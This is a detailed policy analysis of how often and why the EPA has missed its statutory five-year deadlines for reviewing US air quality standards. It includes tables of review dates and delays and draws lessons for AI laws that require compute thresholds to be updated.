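# Missed deadlines for reviewing US air quality standards, and what they teach about laws that require AI thresholds to be updated

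## What must EPA review every five years, and what counts as missing the deadline?

The National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS) are the US federal limits on six common pollutants in outdoor air. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets them under the Clean Air Act, the country's main air pollution law, which since 1977 has required the agency to review them every five years. EPA is routinely late. The first deadline was in 1980, so there are now more than four decades of evidence on whether requiring an agency to update a risk standard on a schedule keeps the standard current. Here, a standard is current if it is set at the level its own legal test would yield on today's evidence. An on-time review is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

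EPA's review deadlines are relevant to people who write laws on artificial intelligence. Some of those laws use an AI threshold, a number above which a model or its developer has extra duties. The number is usually an amount of training compute, which is the total count of arithmetic operations used to train a model (for instance, 10^26). Such a threshold can become outdated quickly as training methods change, so some legislatures have ordered officials to reconsider it on a schedule. Those orders are too recent to have much of a track record.

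### Six pollutants and a legal test

EPA's *NAAQS Review Analysis* lists the six pollutants as carbon monoxide, lead, nitrogen oxides, ozone, particulate matter and sulfur dioxide. Each standard is a maximum concentration over a set averaging time. For example, a state has to keep its annual mean of PM2.5, the particles 2.5 micrometers across or smaller, at or below 9 micrograms per cubic meter, averaged over three years (Vargas 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*).

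Each pollutant has two kinds of standard. Primary standards protect human health, and secondary standards protect "public welfare", which Congress defined broadly to include soils, crops, wildlife, visibility and damage to buildings. As of 2002, EPA had set most secondary standards at the same level as the primary ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards*.

The EPA Administrator must set a primary standard at the level "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety", and the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that costs can't be considered. The Senate committee behind the 1970 version of the law wanted the limits to protect people with asthma or emphysema in their daily activities, and the margin to cover hazards that researchers had not yet found. These requirements don't determine a specific number. The Congressional Research Service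 noted that EPA's 1996 reviews of ozone and particulate matter found no concentration below which harm stops. The Administrator has to choose a level within a range of decreasing risk and defend that choice.

That defense rests on the "air quality criteria", which, despite the name, are a survey of the research on a pollutant. By law the criteria must reflect the latest scientific knowledge. EPA now writes them up as an Integrated Science Assessment, which serves as the scientific basis for reviewing the standard. These documents are long (the 1996 equivalent for particulate matter ran to 2,400 pages), and EPA must review them every five years along with the limits.

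### Section 109(d)(1), phrase by phrase

Section 109(d)(1) of the Clean Air Act contains the duty. It has two sentences, one stating what EPA must do and the other what it may do. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to national air standards, quotes both in full in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026).

The command opens with a date: "Not later than December 31, 1980, and at five-year intervals thereafter". Elsewhere in the same Act, Congress was vaguer, requiring EPA to revise its list of pollutants "from time to time". With wording like that, a judge can only ask whether a delay has become unreasonable. Pratt (1992), writing for the federal appeals court in New York in *American Lung Ass'n v. Reilly*, reasoned that a fixed date leaves nothing to weigh, because Congress has taken away EPA's discretion over timing. Lawyers call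 this a non-discretionary duty, meaning an act that the law orders an agency to perform and that a court can compel. EPA has long read the provision in much the same way. The *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2022), filed over a late review by the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, cites a November 1980 notice in which EPA described the five-year review as a requirement.

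The law next requires EPA to "complete a thorough review". "Complete" means that EPA misses the deadline if a review is still in progress on the due date, however far along it is. Congress did not define "thorough", but the D.C. Circuit took it to mean a comprehensive look at every existing standard and the science under it. EPA has worked pollutant by pollutant, although a literal reading would call for a single review of everything at once. It sometimes reviews a pollutant's primary and secondary standards separately, which gives that pollutant two five-year deadlines. As of 2022, for example, EPA had last completed a review of the primary standard for nitrogen oxides in 2018 and of the secondary standard in 2012.

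The statute also requires the Administrator to make such revisions "as may be appropriate". EPA must finish its review and make any revision it finds appropriate by the deadline. It uses its judgment, under the legal test, to decide whether a revision is appropriate.

The second sentence lets EPA act "earlier or more frequently" than every five years. The D.C. Circuit held in June 2026 that EPA may make such a change, called an off-cycle revision, without a thorough review.

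Congress added these requirements in 1977. The 1970 law that created the standards program allowed EPA to revise a standard whenever it chose, but set no deadline for checking whether a revision was due. The D.C. Circuit called the five-year review an "action-forcing device" to keep standards from lagging too far behind the evidence.

### Reviewing, revising and carrying out

Completing a review, revising the standard if EPA finds that appropriate, and carrying out the revised standard are three separate duties. The five-year deadline covers the first two, and the third follows on a separate timetable.

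In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Thomas* (1989), the Second Circuit held that a trial court can order EPA to decide whether to revise an air quality standard, but can't dictate the decision. EPA had published new criteria for sulfur oxides in 1982 that described the damage from acid rain in some detail, but it then neither revised the standards nor formally declined to. Environmental groups and six states sued in 1985, asking for an order to revise. EPA answered that it was free to do nothing and that no court could review its inaction. The Second Circuit rejected both positions, holding that the Administrator had to make "some formal decision" on whether to revise.

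To meet the deadline, EPA must publish a decision, not just a new survey of the science. The decision can be to keep the existing standard, as EPA did for its primary nitrogen oxides standard in April 2018 and its particulate matter standards in December 2020. Both reviews count as complete. Anyone who thinks such a decision is wrong on the evidence has a different remedy, a petition to the D.C. Circuit, where judges defer heavily to EPA on scientific questions.

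A count of late reviews should leave out missed deadlines for the work that follows a revision. A stricter limit doesn't reduce pollution until EPA has designated which areas of the country meet it and which don't. States and local governments with failing areas then have to write plans to bring pollution down. EPA must make the designations within two years of the new standard. According to Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026), an update by a US law firm, EPA lowered the PM2.5 limit in February 2024, so the designations were due in February 2026. Vargas recounts that in April 2026 health and environmental groups, and then a coalition of state and local governments, sued because EPA had not made them.

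### The science committee's earlier date

The same 1977 amendments set up the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) to review the science alongside EPA. Its seven independent experts must include a member of the National Academy of Sciences, a physician and someone from a state air pollution agency. For each review, CASAC adds consultants to form a larger panel; the panels for ozone and particulate matter in the 1990s had 15 and 21 members. The panel reviews EPA's drafts, asks for improvements, and signs off when it thinks they give an adequate scientific basis for a decision. CASAC also recommends whether to change the standard. The Administrator may depart from its advice on any important point but has to explain why.

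CASAC has its own five-year deadline, which first fell on January 1, 1980, a day short of a year before EPA's. That gives EPA about twelve months after receiving the committee's recommendations to propose a decision, take public comments and publish a final rule. The scientific work has to fit into roughly the first four years, because the committee needs something to review.

### Two ways to count

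How late a review is depends on when the five years start, and there are two defensible ways to count them. One follows the dates in the statute, which are December 31, 1980 and every five years after that, most recently December 31, 2025. The other starts a new five-year period each time EPA completes a review of the standard.

Earlier cases relied on fixed calendar dates. Pratt treated December 31, 1990 as the date by which EPA owed a decision on ozone. The American Lung Association did the same two years later in a suit over particulate matter, asking for a review by December 31, 1995. The judge in that case, whose 1994 opinion appears in the Environmental Law Reporter's *American Lung Ass'n v. Browner* (1995), mentioned that Congress had refused in 1990 to postpone the next fixed date to 1998, so whoever proposed the postponement must have thought the law set a fixed date.

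More recent plaintiffs have counted the five years from EPA's last review. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2023) alleges a deadline of May 18, 2023 for nitrogen oxides, five years after EPA's 2018 decision took effect. The group's 2022 complaint used the same method for three secondary standards. The press has also counted this way. E&E News' *Pruitt outlines plan to overhaul Clean Air Act reviews* (2018) gives the statutory deadline for ozone as October 2020, which is five years after the October 2015 ozone decision and doesn't match a December 31 deadline.

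The two methods can give quite different dates.

| Standard | Last completed review | Next calendar date | Five years from last review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 1994 | December 31, 1995 | 1999 |
| Nitrogen oxides, secondary | June 4, 2012 | December 31, 2015 | June 4, 2017 |
| Particulate matter, secondary | March 18, 2013 | December 31, 2015 | March 18, 2018 |
| Nitrogen oxides, primary | May 18, 2018 | December 31, 2020 | May 18, 2023 |

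When the Center for Biological Diversity sued over nitrogen oxides on September 28, 2023, EPA was a little over four months late by the group's count, but nearly two years and nine months late by the statutory calendar.

The methods also give different results when an agency is repeatedly late. Suppose an agency finishes one review at the end of 1980 and then takes ten years over each of the next three, finishing the last at the end of 2010. Counting from the last review, it has done three reviews, each five years late. By the calendar, seven reviews were due from 1980 through 2010, including the one in 1980, and the agency completed four, so it skipped three. Counting from the last review leaves out earlier lateness because each delay pushes back all the later deadlines.

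Courts have not decided between the two readings. The 1994 opinion on particulate matter sets out both in a footnote without choosing one. White (2008), in *Communities for a Better Environment v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, did the same in a case about carbon monoxide, where EPA had last finished a review in 1994. The judges had no need to decide because EPA was late on either reading in both cases, and admitted it. White did reject a third reading, proposed by EPA, that would have made the deadline depend on when someone sued. The agency argued that if it finished within five years of being sued, it only had to show that its schedule was reasonable.

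The calendar reading seems more natural, since "thereafter" follows a date and not an event. But it can give odd results, such as a second full review of nitrogen oxides falling due 31 months after the first. Plaintiffs also lose little by pleading the later date if it has already passed, because they get a court order either way and a judge can't find that they sued too early. Counting from the last review is more lenient to EPA whenever that review was itself late, so a figure based on that count is a low estimate of EPA's delay.

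The D.C. Circuit made clear that revising a standard early does not excuse EPA from the thorough review due every fifth year. EPA tightened the PM2.5 limit in 2024 without such a review, so that change should not restart the five-year clock. The last thorough review of particulate matter ended in December 2020. The two methods usually give different deadlines, but in this case both put the next one within about a month of the end of 2025.

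## How late have the reviews been?

EPA has finished 27 reviews of its air quality standards since 1980, counting each pollutant separately, and only one came within five years of the review before it. Reviews that covered a primary standard were 6.2 years late on average. In December 2026, all six pollutants were overdue for another review.

### Every completed review since 1980

EPA publishes the dates of its decisions in its *Timeline of Carbon Monoxide (CO) National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)* and in matching timelines for lead, nitrogen dioxide, ozone, particulate matter and sulfur dioxide. In the table below, each review is due five years after EPA published its previous decision on the same standard. Most first reviews were due on December 31, 1980, but those for lead and ozone were due five years after EPA set the lead standard in 1978 and revised the ozone standard in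 1979.

EPA finished its 2018 review of the primary standards for nitrogen dioxide, the gas it measures to track nitrogen oxides, about 3.2 years late. The previous decision came out on February 9, 2010, so the next was due on February 9, 2015, but it did not appear until April 18, 2018. Lion Technology's *EPA Proposes Keeping Current NAAQS for Nitrogen Dioxide*, an article from a company that trains businesses in environmental rules, also gives 2015 as the due date. It says that the Center for Biological Diversity and others sued over the delay, and that EPA then had to sign a final decision within a year. In *Primary National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Oxides of Nitrogen* (2018), EPA kept the existing standards "without revision".

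| Standard | Due | Finished | Years late | Court schedule | Standard changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | Dec 31, 1980 | Sep 13, 1985 | 4.7 | – | Secondary revoked |
| Carbon monoxide | Sep 13, 1990 | Aug 1, 1994 | 3.9 | – | No |
| Carbon monoxide | Aug 1, 1999 | Aug 31, 2011 | 12.1 | Yes | No |
| Lead | Oct 5, 1983 | Nov 12, 2008 | 25.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Lead | Nov 12, 2013 | Oct 18, 2016 | 2.9 | – | No |
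| Nitrogen dioxide | Dec 31, 1980 | Jun 19, 1985 | 4.5 | – | No |
| Nitrogen dioxide | Jun 19, 1990 | Oct 8, 1996 | 6.3 | – | No |
| Nitrogen dioxide, primary | Oct 8, 2001 | Feb 9, 2010 | 8.3 | – | Yes |
| Nitrogen dioxide, secondary | Oct 8, 2001 | Apr 3, 2012 | 10.5 | – | No |
| Nitrogen dioxide, primary | Feb 9, 2015 | Apr 18, 2018 | 3.2 | Yes | No |
| Nitrogen dioxide, secondary | Apr 3, 2017 | Dec 27, 2024 | 7.7 | After a suit | No |
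| Ozone | Feb 8, 1984 | Mar 9, 1993 | 9.1 | After a suit | No |
| Ozone | Mar 9, 1998 | Jul 18, 1997 | 0.6 early | – | Yes |
| Ozone | Jul 18, 2002 | Mar 27, 2008 | 5.7 | – | Yes |
| Ozone | Mar 27, 2013 | Oct 26, 2015 | 2.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Ozone | Oct 26, 2020 | Dec 31, 2020 | 0.2 | – | No |
| Particulate matter | Dec 31, 1980 | Jul 1, 1987 | 6.5 | – | Yes |
| Particulate matter | Jul 1, 1992 | Jul 18, 1997 | 5.0 | After a suit | Yes |
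| Particulate matter | Jul 18, 2002 | Oct 17, 2006 | 4.2 | – | Yes |
| Particulate matter | Oct 17, 2011 | Jan 15, 2013 | 1.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Particulate matter | Jan 15, 2018 | Dec 18, 2020 | 2.9 | – | No |
| Sulfur dioxide, secondary | Dec 31, 1980 | Apr 21, 1993 | 12.3 | After a suit | No |
| Sulfur dioxide, primary | Dec 31, 1980 | May 22, 1996 | 15.4 | After a suit | No |
| Sulfur dioxide, primary | May 22, 2001 | Jun 22, 2010 | 9.1 | – | Yes |
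| Sulfur dioxide, secondary | Apr 21, 1998 | Apr 3, 2012 | 14.0 | – | No |
| Sulfur dioxide, primary | Jun 22, 2015 | Mar 18, 2019 | 3.7 | – | No |
| Sulfur dioxide, secondary | Apr 3, 2017 | Dec 27, 2024 | 7.7 | After a suit | Yes |

"Finished" means the day the decision appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The Administrator signs a decision some weeks earlier, and it takes effect some weeks later, so using either date would shift the results slightly. The joint decisions of 2012 and 2024 on secondary standards appear under both nitrogen dioxide and sulfur dioxide.

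The 2024 decision also kept the secondary standards for particulate matter, but the table leaves that part out because its due date is unclear. The decision was a year early if you count from December 2020, when EPA had also kept those standards, but nearly seven years late if you count from 2013, as the Center for Biological Diversity did.

A "yes" means that EPA made the decision under a court order. EPA noted the carbon monoxide order at the top of its *Review of National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Carbon Monoxide* (2011). Congressional Research Service reports record three more: lead in *Revising the National Ambient Air Quality Standard for Lead* (2010), ozone in *EPA's 2015 Ozone Air Quality Standards* (2017), and the 2013 particulate matter decision in Esworthy's *Air Quality* (2015). "After a suit" means that EPA decided after someone had sued over that standard. A decision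 marked with a dash may still have had a court schedule, so these counts are minimums.

Lead had the longest delay, at 25 years. During that time, EPA produced a survey of the science in 1986, a supplement and a staff paper in 1990, and a strategy for reducing lead exposure in 1991, according to its *Lead (Pb) Air Quality Standards*. None of these was a formal decision on the standard, so the 1978 limit stayed in force until 2008, when EPA cut it by 90%.

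The first sulfur dioxide reviews stalled later in the process, after EPA had published a proposal in April 1988. EPA didn't finish reviewing the secondary standard until 1993. It issued a new proposal for the primary standard in 1994 and finished that review in 1996, eight years after the first proposal.

*Will the Circle Be Unbroken* (Bachmann, 2007), a history of US air quality management by a former EPA official, calls the system "far from perfect" in timeliness and singles out 1977 to 1993 as a period of delayed decisions. But some of the longest delays in the table ended after 1993.

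More recent reviews were less late. The 15 reviews of primary standards that EPA finished from 1985 to 2011 were about eight years late on average. The seven it finished from 2013 to 2020 were 2.4 years late on average, and none was more than 3.7 years late. These averages overstate the improvement because they leave out reviews that EPA hasn't finished. The carbon monoxide review has been overdue since August 2016, and if EPA had completed it on December 5, 2026, it would have been 10.3 years late.

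Counting by the fixed calendar avoids that problem, since a skipped review still counts as one that EPA owed. Excluding the first deadline in 1980, there were nine statutory deadlines from the end of 1985 to the end of 2025. EPA owed a review of the primary standards for six pollutants at each deadline, or 54 reviews in total, and completed 22 of them (41%). It finished reviews for five of the six pollutants in 2006–2010 and again in 2016–2020, but completed no reviews of primary standards in 2001–2005 or 2021–2025.

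### A wider count of Clean Air Act deadlines

People arguing about EPA's lateness sometimes cite an 84% figure from a 2016 study by William Yeatman for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns for less regulation. *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty* reports that EPA missed 84% of the more than 1,000 Clean Air Act deadlines Yeatman checked, by 4.3 years on average. The study covered every major program for stationary sources of pollution, such as power plants and factories.

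NAAQS reviews can make up only a few percent of that total because there have been so few. The study also covers technology standards for new plants, rules on hazardous pollutants, and EPA's decisions on whether to approve state plans for cleaning up the air. The average combines very different delays, such as 7.8 years for rules on whole industries and 1.9 years for decisions on state plans.

Yeatman's earlier study, from 2013, is more relevant here because it left out the state plans and covered three programs, including the five-year review under section 109(d)(1). Competitive Enterprise Institute's *EPA's Woeful Deadline Performance Raises Questions About Agency Competence* reports that 196 of the 200 rules EPA had issued under those programs since 1993 were late, by an average of 2,072 days, or about 5.7 years. Another 212 duties were overdue. In Competitive Enterprise Institute's *EPA's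 Missed Deadlines Causing Widespread Dysfunction*, Yeatman describes the 2016 study as an update of this one with the state plans added. That addition probably explains most of the fall in the share that were late, from 98% to 84%, since the number of deadlines more than tripled.

The institute wants Congress to attach conditions to EPA's funding so that the agency carries out its required duties before programs "of its own choosing". It also objects to deadline suits, which it believes let environmental groups set EPA's agenda. The count of late reviews doesn't depend on these views, because anyone can check it against EPA's own timelines, which show that 26 of 27 air quality reviews finished late. The institute's claim that EPA, not Congress, is to blame needs separate evidence about why the reviews take so long.

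### The position in December 2026

In April 2026, Jenner & Block listed five pollutants whose reviews were overdue. EPA's timelines confirm the year the law firm gave for each pollutant's last review. Among those reviews, EPA's *Review of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Lead* (2016) and *Review of the Primary National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Sulfur Oxides* (2019) both kept the existing standards. The table also includes particulate matter, which the firm didn't list.

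| Pollutant | Last thorough review | Next one due | Overdue on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | Aug 31, 2011 | Aug 31, 2016 | 10 years 3 months |
| Lead | Oct 18, 2016 | Oct 18, 2021 | 5 years 1 month |
| Nitrogen dioxide, primary | Apr 18, 2018 | Apr 18, 2023 | 3 years 7 months |
| Sulfur dioxide, primary | Mar 18, 2019 | Mar 18, 2024 | 2 years 8 months |
| Particulate matter, primary | Dec 18, 2020 | Dec 18, 2025 | 11 months |
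| Ozone | Dec 31, 2020 | Dec 31, 2025 | 11 months |

Counting by the fixed calendar leads to the same conclusion, but with different dates. By that calendar, the carbon monoxide review has been overdue since the end of 2015; the lead, nitrogen dioxide and sulfur dioxide reviews since the end of 2020; and the ozone and particulate matter reviews since the end of 2025. Only the secondary standards that EPA reviewed in December 2024 are not overdue.

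Several of these reviews had barely begun, if at all. EPA asked for new research on ozone in August 2023, according to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS) for Ozone*, but Jenner & Block found in April 2026 that the agency still hadn't issued a plan for the review's scope and schedule. The review of the lead standards had gone further, and EPA listed a science assessment for it. EPA's *Sulfur Dioxide (SO2) Primary Air Quality Standards* still listed the review that ended in 2019 as the "current review", and in January 2025 its *Carbon Monoxide (CO) Air Quality Standards* listed the one from 2011.

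Nitrogen dioxide is the only one of the five with a known court schedule. Jenner & Block reported that no suit was pending to compel that review, but only because the suit had already been settled. *Major EPA air rule kicked to Trump's successor* (Guillén, 2026) reports that the 2024 settlement with environmental groups had required EPA to decide by November 2028. In July 2026 the two sides agreed to move the decision to 2029. Even if EPA meets the new deadline, it will finish more than five and a half years late.

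### Is the particulate matter review overdue too?

EPA tightened the main PM2.5 limit in March 2024, but not as part of a five-year review. EPA's timeline shows the change in the same column as those reviews without distinguishing it. Someone reading only the timeline could wrongly conclude that the next particulate matter review isn't due until 2029, and leave it off the list.

The 2024 change was narrower than a five-year review. EPA relied on its 2019 scientific assessment and a 2022 supplement. According to Vargas, the supplement focused on studies published too late for the 2019 assessment that could help determine whether the standards were adequate or address key scientific questions that had evolved since then.

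In November 2025, under a new administration, EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the 2024 limit, arguing that the change was unlawful because EPA had not done a thorough review. It pointed out that it had conceded, while writing the rule, that the supplement "did not comprise a full review of the criteria and standards". The judges upheld the limit, but by EPA's own account the 2024 change did not take the place of the five-year review due in December 2025, which is now overdue.

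A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether EPA may revise a standard outside the regular review cycle without a thorough review, according to the Chamber's *EPA Rule Revising PM NAAQS*. A win for the coalition could undo the 2024 limit, but it wouldn't make the work behind that limit a thorough review.

### Two ozone reviews that were on time

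Under each way of counting, one review finished on time with no skipped deadline before it. These were two different reviews, both of ozone.

The 1997 review was the only one on time, if the deadline is counted from the previous decision. EPA finished it four years and four months after its decision of March 1993, which was itself nine years late. By the fixed calendar, the 1997 review was due at the end of 1995, so it was about 18 months late. EPA published it on the same day as its decision on particulate matter, over which the American Lung Association had sued.

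The review of 2020 has a better claim. EPA published that decision on December 31, 2020, the exact date in the statute, though 66 days after the fifth anniversary of the previous one. (The particulate matter decision came out 13 days earlier, but EPA had skipped the date before that, at the end of 2015.)

EPA finished the 2020 ozone review unusually fast, two and a half years after it asked for research in June 2018. By Esworthy's dates, the particulate matter decision signed in December 2012 came about five and a half years after EPA's request for research. EPA had begun that review only eight months after its previous decision and still missed the deadline by more than a year. The next particulate matter review took six years.

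Part of the difference was that EPA skipped steps. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's timeline shows that in October 2018 EPA gave the ozone review to its science committee, CASAC, without the larger expert panel that usually helps the committee. In 2019 EPA released its draft policy analysis about a month after its draft science assessment, before CASAC had met to discuss either. Eighteen former members of the ozone panel asked EPA to suspend the review, and CASAC urged the agency to bring the panel back.

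In April 2020 EPA's Administrator, Andrew Wheeler, wrote to the chair of CASAC that the agency meant to meet its 2020 deadline. He acknowledged that this would mean leaving many of the committee's "more substantial or cross-cutting" comments on the science assessment for the next review.

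## Why do the reviews take longer than five years?

The reviews take longer than five years partly because EPA starts them late. It opened its current review of the nitrogen dioxide standards only four months before that review was due. Most recent reviews have also taken more than five years once they began, because EPA writes a series of long documents, largely one after another, and takes most of them to its science committee, CASAC. The ozone review that ended in 2020 took two and a half years, so EPA can meet the deadline, though with a somewhat less thorough review.

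### The steps of a review

EPA's *Overview of the Environmental Protection Agency's Process for Reviewing the National Ambient Air Quality Standards* (2024) divides a review into planning, assessment and decision. Two offices do most of the work. A center in EPA's research office writes the Integrated Science Assessment for every pollutant, and an office in the air program runs the review and writes the later documents.

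The early steps of a review can be slow. According to EPA's *Integrated Science Assessment for Oxides of Nitrogen* (2026), the agency opened its current review of the primary nitrogen dioxide standards on December 9, 2022 with a call for information, which gave the public 60 days to send in research. It received eight comments. EPA published the first two volumes of its review plan 15 months later, in March 2024. They covered the history of the standards and the questions the science assessment had to answer. CASAC's expert panel discussed the plan, and EPA received two public comments on it.

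EPA searched for papers published between March 2014 and June 2023. Software ranked the results by likely relevance. In each field, staff read titles and abstracts until the software estimated they had found 95% of the relevant papers. They read the papers that passed this screening in full and judged the quality of each study. Outside experts commented on preliminary chapters at four online workshops, which EPA announced in September 2024. The original search was more than a year old by then, so EPA repeated part of it in November 2024. The draft came out on July 17, 2026, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, the federal office that represents small businesses in rulemaking. That was 43 months after the call for information.

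Most of the formal steps were still to come. CASAC's panel reviews the draft at public meetings and writes a report, on which the seven-member committee votes. EPA then revises the assessment and sometimes issues a second draft. EPA uses the assessment's conclusions about which harms the pollutant causes to decide what to model in the risk and exposure assessment. That second assessment estimates the harm that would remain if the air just met the current standard or a stricter one. EPA then sets out the Administrator's options in a policy assessment. CASAC reviews both the risk and exposure assessment and the policy assessment, and advises on the standard itself when it reviews the latter.

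EPA proposes a decision only after this work is done. The public usually has 45 to 90 days to comment, with at least one hearing, and EPA has to answer every significant comment when it publishes the final decision. EPA reported 60,000 comments for particulate matter in 2020.

The ozone review of 2018–2020 went through these later steps quickly. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's timeline, CASAC agreed on its report four and a half months after the draft science assessment came out. EPA finished the policy assessment three and a half months after that, proposed a decision six weeks later, and published the final decision another five and a half months later. At that pace, EPA would decide on nitrogen dioxide in October 2027, but its revised settlement allows it until 2029.

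The table compares these two reviews with the one for lead, using dates from EPA's list of notices and from EPA's *Lead (Pb) Standards*.

| Months after the call for information | Ozone (June 2018) | Lead (July 2020) | Nitrogen dioxide (December 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review plan | 14 | At least 18 | 15 |
| Draft science assessment | 15 | 32 | 43 |
| Final science assessment | By 23 | 42 | Later than 43 |
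| Final decision | 30 | Later than 77 | 73 or later |

The reviews differ most in the time before the first draft of the science assessment. For ozone, EPA published that draft five weeks after the review plan, so staff must have been writing it before the plan was finished. For nitrogen dioxide, EPA published the draft 28 months after the plan.

The review of the lead standard lost time at a later stage. EPA finished the science assessment in January 2024, and almost three years later it still had not decided on the standard.

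### Late starts

A review can also run late because EPA starts it late. EPA issued its call for information on nitrogen dioxide 56 months after its last decision on the primary standards. The wait was 45 months for lead and 32 months for each of the last two ozone reviews. In each case, EPA had less than 30 months left before the five-year deadline, and even the hurried ozone review took 30 months.

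EPA has missed deadlines even when it started a review promptly, as it did with the particulate matter review that ended in 2012. The ozone review that ended in 2015 took about seven of the seven and a half years between decisions. A review that long would have missed the five-year deadline even if EPA had started it the day after the previous decision.

Some reviews haven't started. In July 2026, the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff and appointees, listed ongoing reviews only for lead, ozone and nitrogen dioxide in *EPN, UCS, and former chartered CASAC Members' Comments for the Public Meeting* (2026).

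EPA published the first two volumes of its plan for the current ozone review in December 2024, 16 months after its call for information, although Jenner & Block wrote in April 2026 that the agency had not issued a plan.

### Is there too much research to review?

The volume of research is an obvious possible cause. Staff have to condense thousands of studies into each science assessment (Reilly 2025, *'Quite a loss'*, E&E News). For nitrogen dioxide, EPA has tried to reduce this work with screening software and narrower rules on which studies count as relevant. For example, it generally leaves out studies of populations whose average exposure was above 22 parts per billion, a level that few US monitors exceed.

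The volume of research isn't the main reason reviews run late. Ozone and particulate matter attract the most research, yet EPA finished its ten reviews of them since 1980 an average of 3.7 years late, compared with 8.3 years for its twelve reviews of primary standards for the other four pollutants. The delays have also shrunk since the 1980s, while the literature has grown. A large literature probably lengthens the assessment step, but it can't explain why EPA waited 56 months before opening the nitrogen dioxide review.

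### Too few staff, or too low a priority?

Reviews of all six pollutants depend on the same two offices, so they can easily end up in a queue. Between its 2018 decision on nitrogen dioxide and the start of the next review, EPA finished reviews of sulfur dioxide, particulate matter and ozone and began one of lead.

EPA finished most of its pending reviews in 2006–2010 and again in 2016–2020, so its offices could handle nearly the full workload in some periods. In 2021–2025 they finished no review of a primary standard, but EPA rewrote the PM2.5 limit, reconsidered its ozone decision and completed a joint review of secondary standards.

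The Competitive Enterprise Institute blames EPA's priorities. It argues that the agency has never made meeting Clean Air Act deadlines a priority when planning its budget requests, and has never told Congress that it has too many deadlines or asked for relief. Reviews could start late because EPA has other priorities or because it has too few staff, and the dates don't show which. But if the institute is right that EPA never asked for relief, a staff shortage is partly a result of EPA's priorities.

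EPA also chose much of the workload itself. The Congressional Research Service found in 2002 that the Clean Air Act requires the survey of the science, the CASAC review and the rulemaking procedure, but that EPA had added the staff paper, which became today's policy assessment. The Act doesn't require the review plan or the expert workshops either. These steps may well improve the decision, but an Administrator could shorten or drop them without asking Congress.

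### The ban on weighing costs

The ban on considering costs, which the Supreme Court confirmed in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), could encourage delay. An Administrator who thinks a stricter limit would cost too much cannot give that as a reason for keeping the old one. If the evidence supports a stricter limit, the easiest way to avoid the cost is to put off the decision. Delay is tempting because the limits affect where companies can build or expand plants. Jenner & Block says reviews have become politicized because of these economic effects.

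A presidential order requires an economic analysis of major rules, so EPA has to calculate the costs of a standard even though it is not allowed to use that analysis to choose the standard.

If reluctance to impose costs were the main cause of delay, reviews that changed a standard should have been later than reviews that kept it. For primary standards, reviews that led to a change were 6.7 years late on average, compared with 5.7 years for those that didn't. But the whole gap comes from one review of the lead standard, which was 25 years late. Without it, the average for changed standards falls to 4.7 years. This is a weak test, because a reluctant Administrator might stall for years and then keep the standard anyway.

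Technology standards offer a better comparison. They require factories and power plants to achieve a certain level of pollution control and, according to Bachmann, take feasibility and cost into account. The Competitive Enterprise Institute found an average delay of 7.8 years for industry-wide rules, which are largely technology standards. The average for reviews of primary air quality standards is shorter, at 6.2 years, though it comes from a different count. These figures provide no evidence that letting EPA weigh costs makes it meet its deadlines.

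The ban on considering costs is also too old to explain why delays were worse in some periods than in others. In 1980, before EPA finished any of the late reviews, the D.C. Circuit rejected the lead industry's argument for considering costs.

### New presidents and old decisions

A five-year review always spans a presidential election, and new administrations sometimes reopen the last decision. In October 2021 EPA announced that it would reconsider the ozone standard it had kept ten months earlier under President Trump. In draft policy assessments issued in April 2022 and March 2023, EPA staff supported keeping the limit at 70 parts per billion. But in June 2023 a majority of CASAC's members recommended a limit between 55 and 60.

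Two months later EPA dropped the reconsideration and announced a new statutory review. It had spent 22 of the 60 months between deadlines on work that ended without a decision. The new review could reuse some of that work, but it had to begin with a new call for research. EPA may have been reluctant to tighten the standard, or it may have judged that the 2020 science was getting old. It had only 28 months left to finish the ozone review due at the end of 2025.

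### No penalty for missing the date

The Clean Air Act has no rule that takes effect automatically when the agency misses a review deadline, so the old standard stays in force. An Administrator who starts late or moves staff to other work faces no consequences unless someone sues.

It is hard to say how much the lack of a penalty for missing the deadline matters on its own, because Congress has never attached one to any of these reviews, which leaves no case for comparison. But it makes every other cause of delay worse. An agency short of staff has to put something off, and a review with no penalty for lateness is one of the easiest things to postpone.

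### Two attempts to go faster

EPA has changed its process at least twice in the hope of faster reviews. Bachmann noted in 2007 that the agency had just announced changes to an approach it had used for 25 years. Under that approach, EPA wrote an encyclopedic "criteria document" and then a staff paper setting out the policy options. EPA replaced the criteria document with the Integrated Science Assessment and dropped the staff paper, but brought the staff paper back in 2009 as the policy assessment.

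Even with the new documents, the next reviews of particulate matter and ozone took longer than five years. Reviews finished after 2009 were less late than earlier ones, but several were on court schedules, so the new process can't explain all of the improvement.

EPA made its second attempt to speed up the reviews in May 2018, with a memorandum from Scott Pruitt, its Administrator at the time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* (2020), EPA planned to fold the risk assessment into the policy assessment and to release some drafts to CASAC together. It also planned to ask the committee about the harmful side effects of complying with a standard, which would have added work. Later in 2018, EPA disbanded the specialist panel it had formed in 2015 for the particulate matter review and left the job to CASAC's seven members.

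The ozone and particulate matter reviews both ended in December 2020, but only the ozone review is a reasonable test of the new process, because the particulate matter review was already well under way in 2018. For ozone, EPA broke with its usual practice and released the draft policy assessment before CASAC had commented on the science. In the review of lead, the science assessment took ten months to go from draft to final, so the overlap on ozone probably saved EPA several months. EPA saved more time by writing the ozone science assessment alongside the review plan.

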